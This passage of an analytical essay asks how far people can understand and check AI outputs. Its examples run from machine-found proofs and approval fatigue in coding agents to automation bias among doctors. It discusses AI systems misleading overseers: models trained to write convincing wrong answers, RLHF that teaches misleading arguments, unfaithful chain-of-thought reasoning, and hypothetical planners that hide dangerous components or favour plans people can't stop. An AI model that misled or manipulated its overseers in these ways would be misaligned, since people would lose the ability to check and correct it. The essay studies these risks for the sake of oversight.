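Aaronson reported that OpenAI's model had spent about three hours of heavy computation on each problem. If four specialists needed three weeks to understand each of the 372 results, they would do almost 4,500 person-weeks of work, or more than 90 working years for one person. The estimate is crude, and many of the results are probably easier than Unique Games. But in August, Tao (2026) had already predicted in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that machine proofs would accumulate faster than people could check them, write them up readably and absorb them.

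Tao also said that AI write-ups often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. Human authors leave signs of struggle, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Better prose may not help, because a text that makes every step look equally easy removes those signs. Users of a tool would have the same difficulty with a smooth report on a complicated plan, since they have little time and need to know which parts to read closely.

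Readable proofs can also be wrong. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much quantum computers can gain on questions about most random inputs. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, then retracted it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. In November 2026 an AI system produced a proof with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reported that month that experts had gone through and understood it. Because of the certificate, they could start reading with much less fear that the argument would turn out to be wrong.

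Later that month OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which also passed Lean, as the mathematicians Gil Kalai and Sophie Huiberts reported. The conjecture held that any two corners of a many-dimensional solid are joined by a path along its edges no longer than some fixed power of the number of sides. A high enough power covers any single solid, so the disproof has to describe an endless family of solids and prove that the paths they require outgrow every power. That gives a reader much more to absorb than the 216 characters of the Jacobian example.

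### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only in Lean, as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish. Alpöge first said he had withheld the written version because it was over 250,000 pages long. He later admitted this was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

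One independent checker accepted the whole Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the wording of the theorem, and said they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A few days later, Buzzard remarked, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

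People did understand parts of the proof quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide begun on the day of the release, divides the argument into 14 components. The last part is fairly conventional. The hypothesis places certain zeros of the zeta function on a single line. A zero to the right of the line would show up in running totals over the prime numbers. The proof gives an upper bound on such totals over long stretches, and standard analysis shows that this bound rules out such a zero. A known symmetry of the function then excludes zeros to the left.

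The difficult part is the bound, which combines constructions from several advanced fields. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, produced a 265-page draft guide within two days, with help from three AI systems. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide derives the theorem from the bound, but the bound rests on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. Readers were therefore in much the same position as with the Pythagorean triples, where they could follow a short argument from a fact that only the computation supported.

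The length of the original proof was a poor guide to how complicated the theorem was. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The readable edition is clearer but about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. A person reading ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, could finish it in about two months, but might still not understand the argument.

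On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to a packed lecture theatre in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), so efforts to explain it were well under way after eleven days. The neuroscientist Zador wrote in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians could yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compared Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search, but warned that he was not a mathematician and had generated his analysis automatically.

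The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, so an unexplained one hardly counts. For a tool's user, whether an unexplained proof is enough depends on what the proof is for. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have published hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The certified theorem confirms all of them, even if nobody understands the proof. But a number theorist who wants to adapt the method to another function needs to know why the bound holds.

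Anthropic had handled a smaller result more considerately in August. Claude had raised the proven share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts, which Anthropic released when it announced a formal proof. This left the work of explanation to the developer, who could do it before publication, rather than to curious readers.

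### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Chess can test whether people can learn an idea that a machine has never put into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lacked.

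Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along lines of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. They treated a consistent difference as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. They also discarded candidates that human games already illustrated well.

Four leading grandmasters then solved positions without help, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. That is encouraging, but each player saw only a few dozen positions, so the smallest gain may amount to one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, and it measured agreement with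 AlphaZero's moves, not success in later games.

The concepts stayed partly opaque, because the players learned them from examples and nobody had a definition to give them. A report made of examples can therefore improve an expert's judgement even if the expert can't say exactly what has changed. It also needs an expert reader, because a beginner shown the same positions would probably learn very little.

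### When the reader is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but it was the human solutions that contained the errors.

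These problems were within human reach, so they don't test whether people can understand results beyond it. They do show that a reviewer who treats their own answer as the standard will reject some good reports along with the bad ones. The physicists could settle the disagreements because both sides had written down a calculation, so someone could look for the step where the calculations diverged. Two conflicting forecasts of how a new tax would affect employment may have no such step, because the forecasters can both reason correctly from different assumptions.

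### Microscope AI

Schut's study is a small example of *microscope AI*, a proposal by Chris Olah that Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Under his proposal, developers would train a model to predict some part of the world. Instead of asking the model for advice, researchers would examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own plans.

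This avoids a weakness of tool AI as Karnofsky described it, because the user doesn't rely on the model's report about itself, so a fluent but misleading report can't do harm. The people who act also understand their plan, because they devised it. But the proposal doesn't remove the reporting bottleneck. Researchers still have to find the useful knowledge among a very large number of internal features and then absorb it. If the model represents the world in a way that matches no human concept, they may not recognise what they find.

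One of the best results so far comes from medicine. In early 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, studied how a model trained on DNA fragments that circulate in the blood could help identify people with Alzheimer's disease. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. They then built a much simpler test from fragment lengths, which also worked on patients from a separate group.

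A doctor can understand a test based on fragment lengths, and a laboratory can repeat it without the original model. But the finding doesn't explain why the disease would produce this pattern, and only larger trials can establish whether the test is useful in a clinic. Fragment length is also a single, simple feature, whereas much of a model's skill may come from thousands of small regularities, none of which would be worth reporting separately.

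### What clear answers cost

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. The standard early experiment is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), which used school mathematics problems with known answers.

A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each was correct. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds, which made it harder to fool, and repeated the cycle. Finally, people with limited time judged solutions from different stages of training.

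When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose the most, but its solutions became harder to follow. Human judges made nearly twice as many mistakes on them as on solutions from before that training. Training the model to write solutions that could be checked kept them about as easy to judge as before, but raised accuracy only about half as much.

More worryingly, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, even as they became better at judging the helpful ones. The same process taught a model both to write clearly for an honest purpose and to write convincing errors. Clear prose is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, unless the reader knows what the developers rewarded.

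Later work suggests that users can sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, though it used more computation overall. The Riemann proof suggests another way to preserve accuracy. Claude and Alpöge first found a proof without regard for readers, and Claude then helped other people rewrite it. The checkers confirmed that the new version proves exactly the same theorems. Developers can separate the search from the explanation in this way whenever they can confirm that the two agree.

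### From theorems to plans

Explanations worked best when something else guaranteed that the answer was correct, the ideas were already familiar, and the readers were outstanding specialists who had weeks to study the result. Alman, Vassilevska Williams, Dunn and Moshkovitz had each spent years on the problem or on the techniques that solved it. A minister reading a plan that combines economics, engineering and public health is unlikely to be an expert in all three.

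Mathematicians can also take their time to understand a result. The Riemann hypothesis won't become false while they study the bound, and hundreds of papers can already use it. But a plan to contain an epidemic loses value each day that officials spend trying to understand it. If they act before they understand it, they have no equivalent of a Lean certificate to guard against errors in the plan.

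Mistaken explanations are also harder to catch outside mathematics. A mathematician who misunderstood the 3SUM algorithm would soon find out, because the next proof would fail. Suppose instead that a system recommends a new hospital rota, with the explanation that fewer handovers between shifts will shorten waiting times. Waiting times fall, but only because a winter flu outbreak has ended. The managers conclude that the explanation was right and introduce the rota at ten other hospitals.

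People also had help from AI, which is another reason for caution. Moshkovitz worked through her proof with Astra, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. In both cases a certificate had already settled whether the theorem was true. But people who ask one system to explain another's tax plan have to judge the plan and the explanation together, and the people in OpenAI's experiment got worse at that kind of judgement when a model was trained to mislead them.

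## What a human's approval of a report is worth

Karnofsky expected a tool to make mistakes but saw no reason for it to trick its user, so a careful reader could hope to notice a bad plan before anyone carried it out. His critics answered that a report can mislead people even if nothing in the system aims to.

### Leaving out what matters

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong predicted that a request to prevent human suffering would produce a very long list of plans, such as killing everyone with plagues, killing everyone with nuclear weapons, or lobotomising everyone by surgery. The list might contain no acceptable plan, but he thought it would still be useful because the developers would see that the system had misunderstood them and could correct it. Problems arise when people see only summaries, because the system then needs a rule for what makes a good summary.

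One possible rule is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good. Depending on how the designers define "agree", the top-ranked plan could then be to kill all humans, summarised as "cure all humans". Another is a fixed list of things that every summary must cover. If the designers leave something off the list, such as people's freedom to run their own lives, Armstrong expected the system to suppress it ruthlessly.

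Suppose a town asks for a plan to shorten bus journeys, and the system ranks plans by travel time, cost and emissions, and reports on the same measures. It finds that skipping the stops outside the hospital and the care home saves the most time. Nobody told the system to count how far passengers have to walk, so the report doesn't mention it. Such omissions are systematic, because a plan rises in the ranking partly by sacrificing things that nobody measures, and the report leaves out those same things.

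The designers can't solve this by comparing several summaries and choosing the best, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong thought spot-checks were the best they could do, but that the checks offered little security.

A commenter replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, whereas Karnofsky probably had in mind one whose knowledge and inferences programmers could read. Another gave the example of a spam filter, whose programmers know why the method works and what to adjust, even though nobody can make sense of every number inside it. A third pointed out that more accurate filters were usually harder to interpret. Large language models are much harder to interpret than spam filters, so their users depend heavily on the summary.

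### Reports chosen for their effect

Karnofsky's tool scores each action by what would happen if people carried it out. Another program might score each report by what would happen if people read it. The two descriptions are easy to confuse, but the second program's scores depend on how readers react to the report.

Commenters on Armstrong's essay illustrated the difference with a request for a sturdy bridge. Suppose design A would produce a bridge worth 100 points and design B one worth 80. Officials would approve A's plain report 50% of the time and B's stirring report 90% of the time. The first program ranks A higher because its bridge is better. The second calculates an expected value of 50 points for showing A and 72 for showing B, so it shows B. If it can also choose the wording, it will choose the wording most likely to win approval. One commenter saw an advantage in this because officials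 would never approve a plan to kill everyone, so the second program would rank such a plan low.

Armstrong argued that a tool would favour plans that people can't or won't stop. He imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first two deaths and give up, so the plan would fail and score badly. A plan that stayed attractive until it was too late to stop it would score well. Even Karnofsky's kind of program could favour such plans, because an accurate forecast of a plan's results includes the chance that people will abandon it.

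In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky considered ways designers might score the report itself and found a fault in each. They could reward the accuracy of what the user comes to believe, but in the "cheapest cure" example, the patient who reads that death is certain and near does die, so the forecast is accurate and would pass a check on the system's honesty. If they reward good outcomes, a false statement scores well whenever believing it leads the user to do something the system counts as good. If they reward the user's happiness, the best report may be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

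Yudkowsky didn't claim that any of these failures was certain. They also don't apply to Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure, if it can be made to work, or to a system without a motive to mislead. *Predictors built to have no interest in how their answers are used* examines systems without that motive.

### The malaria cure

In October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dario Amodei, who later became the head of Anthropic, and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt joined them. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky thought the Google Maps AGI was not all that safe, because people would follow its recommendations without really understanding them. Steinhardt joked that he never followed Google Maps without understanding it,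 because its suggestions were so bad. But a tool with a better record gives its users less reason to check its recommendations.

Yudkowsky imagined people asking an AI system for code to run a protein laboratory that could help cure malaria. The code does what they want, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, which serves the same goal by another route. The system doesn't conceal the seed, but nothing in the system's design marks it as important enough to point out. The system's explanation is too hard to follow, and its readers decide, "Whatever, let's just do this and cure some malaria."

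Amodei replied that developers would have tools for printing out the system's internal state. He said they could miss the extra AI only if those tools were unclear or showed it as a small detail, which surprised him because a protein laboratory and an AI are plainly different things. Yudkowsky answered that the printout might label the component a "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

Amodei then suggested looking at predictions instead of labels. The system's own forecasts would show that a world with the extra AI would at some point diverge from a world without it. Yudkowsky accepted that people could catch errors this way, unless somebody had prevented the system from looking more than a year ahead, believing this would stop it from making long-term plans. Steinhardt found the objection strange. Yudkowsky said that everyone favoured a different set of restrictions and that the sets contradicted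 each other. He compared adding restrictions to playing whack-a-mole, because some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, help with almost any goal, and each restriction blocks only one way of pursuing them.

Amodei also proposed limiting feedback. Google Maps stores very little between requests, so a driver who asks again after a mile gets a fresh calculation. A planner could also store as little as possible, and its designers could change it significantly after a certain number of rounds of advice and response. Yudkowsky answered that the parts of a large project have to fit together. If a system designs an aircraft wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the aircraft to suit the wing, whatever made it manipulate its users the first time will make it do so again.

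That is a good answer if the system can work out how to manipulate people from general knowledge. It is weaker if the system must learn by trial and error which wording works on a particular official, because wiping its memory erases what it learned. Amodei claimed only that such limits would reduce the danger.

Amodei called the difficulty of making a system transparent the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky said if building a safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. But he thought researchers usually look first for an algorithm that works, and if making it transparent proves difficult, they use it anyway.

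### Training on approval

In 2012, Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. Experiments can now roughly measure that gain as the share of bad results that reviewers reject.

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people will favour. RLHF therefore selects answers partly for their effect on readers.

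*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

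| Task and training signal | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a model of how people judge such arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, with a model of general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests in place of ratings | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

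Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so random guesses would be wrong half the time. The readers in the first row ended up doing worse than that.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. They also wrote tangled programs that reviewers could judge only by testing. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same task passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy for reviewers to find. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

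However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment. The training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The model that scored the answers was not given the passages. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still raise its score by arguing convincingly.

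Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw scores rise while accuracy fell. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human reviewers. They also accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, which has already affected commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

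The figures in the table therefore probably overstate what ordinary training does. They may be a better guide to cases where the people rating the answers can't see the relevant facts, such as the long-term effects of an economic plan. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because a capable planner would know far more than the model in the experiment and could often win approval by being right.

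### Stated reasons and real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like an easily obtained version of the readout Amodei wanted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that the readout would be reliable if information from the question reached the answer through the written reasoning. If information also goes directly from the question to the answer, the reasoning may sound plausible but omit what determined the answer.

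Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint, such as "the answer is C", in the question. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of such work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, a model worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The review also cites a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

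Written reasoning can be misleading even without a hint. A model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on a stored pattern for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

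That example also supports Amodei's view. Researchers found the stored pattern by tracing the model's internal features, without relying on its description of itself. But the task was a two-digit sum, and they would have far more to trace in the design of a protein laboratory.

A model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, according to evidence cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The paper also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model continues to write long after it has settled on its answer. Evidence in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) indicates that the reasoning of models trained to reason at length is more faithful than that of other models, but still far from perfect. These findings are somewhat reassuring about complicated plans, which a model probably can't produce without working through them in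 writing, but less so about a justification that the model writes after choosing the plan.

Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of a model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

Written reasoning can help a reader catch errors even if the model reached its answer by another route. A radiologist, for example, can check each step against the scan. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists the most, making them 12.2% more accurate than without any AI support. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

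A radiologist who reads a system's argument for a diagnosis can't treat it as a complete record of what influenced the answer. The argument may be enough to check whether the diagnosis fits the scan. But someone who wants to know whether a system had an unstated reason for recommending a plan also needs a complete record of what influenced the recommendation.

### Doctors with faulty advice

The reader may also miss a fault that is in plain sight. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Psychologists first described it in aviation, but some of the best evidence now comes from medicine, because experimenters can plant errors in cases with known answers.

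*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. What they were told was a new AI product suggested how suspicious each one looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The product was fictional and made errors unusually often, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals. But the radiologists had the image in front of them and the skill to read it, and even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

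*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

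The doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by nearly 29 percentage points. The harm occurred even though using the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

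The comparison group had sound advice, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment, which compared the performance of 223 health professionals with and without advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. A planner whose results are too hard for its users to check would therefore give them the reports they are least likely to question. *How much performance is lost by waiting for a human decision* covers whether people with such a tool still do better overall.

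Evidence from real clinics is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The doctors evidently didn't hand their decisions over to the chatbot. However, nobody planted errors, so the trial doesn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

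### Approving commands all day

Coding agents provide the largest record of human sign-off in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous ones, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5%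 when it came after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so human sign-off would have raised the share of commands blocked by little more than half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial interest in asking customers fewer questions. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful with their employer's database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

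Many people avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed it or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. Almost half have written rules that let commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Blockchain News reported that the share had passed 40% by about 750 sessions of use. Some of these users may have correctly learned that the agent rarely does harm.

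### When sign-off protects

Human sign-off gives real protection when people have few decisions to make, have the knowledge and time to judge each report, and can see and reverse the consequences.

The number of decisions matters because attention is limited. A developer who gets 200 requests a day and gives each one 30 seconds spends an hour and 40 minutes on them. Claude Code's users treat its plans very differently from its commands, rejecting 39% of the plans, which come up less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about. Many of the rejected plans were probably inconvenient rather than dangerous, but the rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

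Visible and reversible consequences give people more than one chance to catch a mistake. Someone who notices a fault only 13.6% of the time would catch it about 77% of the time with ten independent chances. Reading the same misleading report ten times doesn't provide independent chances, but reading it once and then checking what is happening in the world nine times comes much closer. Amodei similarly said in 2013 that a tool would be much less dangerous if its plans went wrong gradually, because people would stop following its advice. He said the dangerous case was a long run of good recommendations followed by a catastrophic one.

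Whether a reader can use a report at all often depends on their knowledge and time. In Wen's reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could answer the questions that misled reviewers who had three minutes. More time would not have helped someone who couldn't understand the passage. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as beginners did.

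Yudkowsky's malaria example involves only one decision, and the people reading the report could take months to make it. They would still approve the code if they couldn't understand the explanation, and the extra AI might do nothing visible until it was too late to remove. They could first run the code on an isolated computer, which would turn an irreversible decision into a test they could stop. But the test would reveal the danger only if the extra AI behaved the same way there as it would in the laboratory.

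## Predictors built to have no interest in how their answers are used

A system that only makes predictions, with no stake in how people use them, would not have the reason to mislead people that a system trained on their approval has. Participants in the October 2013 meeting disagreed about whether anyone could build a powerful system of this kind. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei found an "oracle-like" question-answering system "relatively plausible", while Yudkowsky thought it "really hard". He believed a very powerful AGI would have to optimise itself towards goals during development, so its builders could not simply leave the goals out.

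Language models have since given Steinhardt and Amodei some support. A network trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text can answer a wide range of questions. But much of that text comes from people who are arguing, selling or lying, and a network that imitates them well also reproduces those habits.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a system could be dangerous even if it wanted nothing, because a powerful search may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) without a capacitor, which engineers considered essential. The winning circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified. The program arrived at this design just by varying circuits and keeping those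 that scored well. Bostrom added that a sophisticated search might also plan its own work, and that the plan could include getting more computers.

A system that is indifferent to how people use its answers can still give them a terrible plan. Indifference removes only the incentive to mislead, and it is hard to achieve because rewarding a predictor for accuracy can give it an incentive to influence the outcome.

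### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasters often use *proper scoring rules*, which give people their best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. These rules work only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

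Suppose a newspaper publishes a system's forecast of whether there will be a run on a bank, with customers rushing to withdraw their money. A run is 95% likely if the system predicts one, because the forecast frightens customers, and 10% likely if it predicts calm. The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes the system by log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what then happened.

- A forecast of 95% costs 0.07 bits if the run happens and 4.32 bits if it doesn't. The average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits.
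- A forecast of 10% costs 3.32 bits if the run happens and 0.15 bits if it doesn't. The average is 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits.

Both forecasts are accurate, but announcing the run scores better because it leaves less doubt about the outcome. The scoring rule does not count the customers' losses.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a bank whose chance of a run rises smoothly with the announced probability *p*. The chance is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are called fixed points because announcing them makes the true chance equal to the forecast. None of them gets the best score under the logarithmic rule, however. The best forecast is about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%. The system loses a little by overstating the danger, but it gains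 more by making the run more certain.

The researchers proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For questions with two possible outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence. No rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate two-outcome questions, in a model that includes audits.

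A forecast at a fixed point may still do harm. In the example, 10% and 90% are both fixed points with the same average penalty, so rewarding accuracy gives the predictor no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a forecaster, with each round treating the previous round's outcomes as given, leads to forecasts at or near fixed points. Trained this way, the forecaster learns to match the world without being rewarded for changing it.

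### Scoring the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for a design that would be safe even with a hostile oracle. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would bring it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

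1. A user asks for a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random device decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people do see it, but the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before they read it.
4. Occasionally the device hides the answer for good, which the researchers call an *erasure*. An automatic program waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

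The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It earns the most reward by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and the public forecast would have been correct only if it were 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

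A prediction of what will happen if nobody acts on it is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, engineers who ask whether a dam will fail need to know what will happen if they do nothing.

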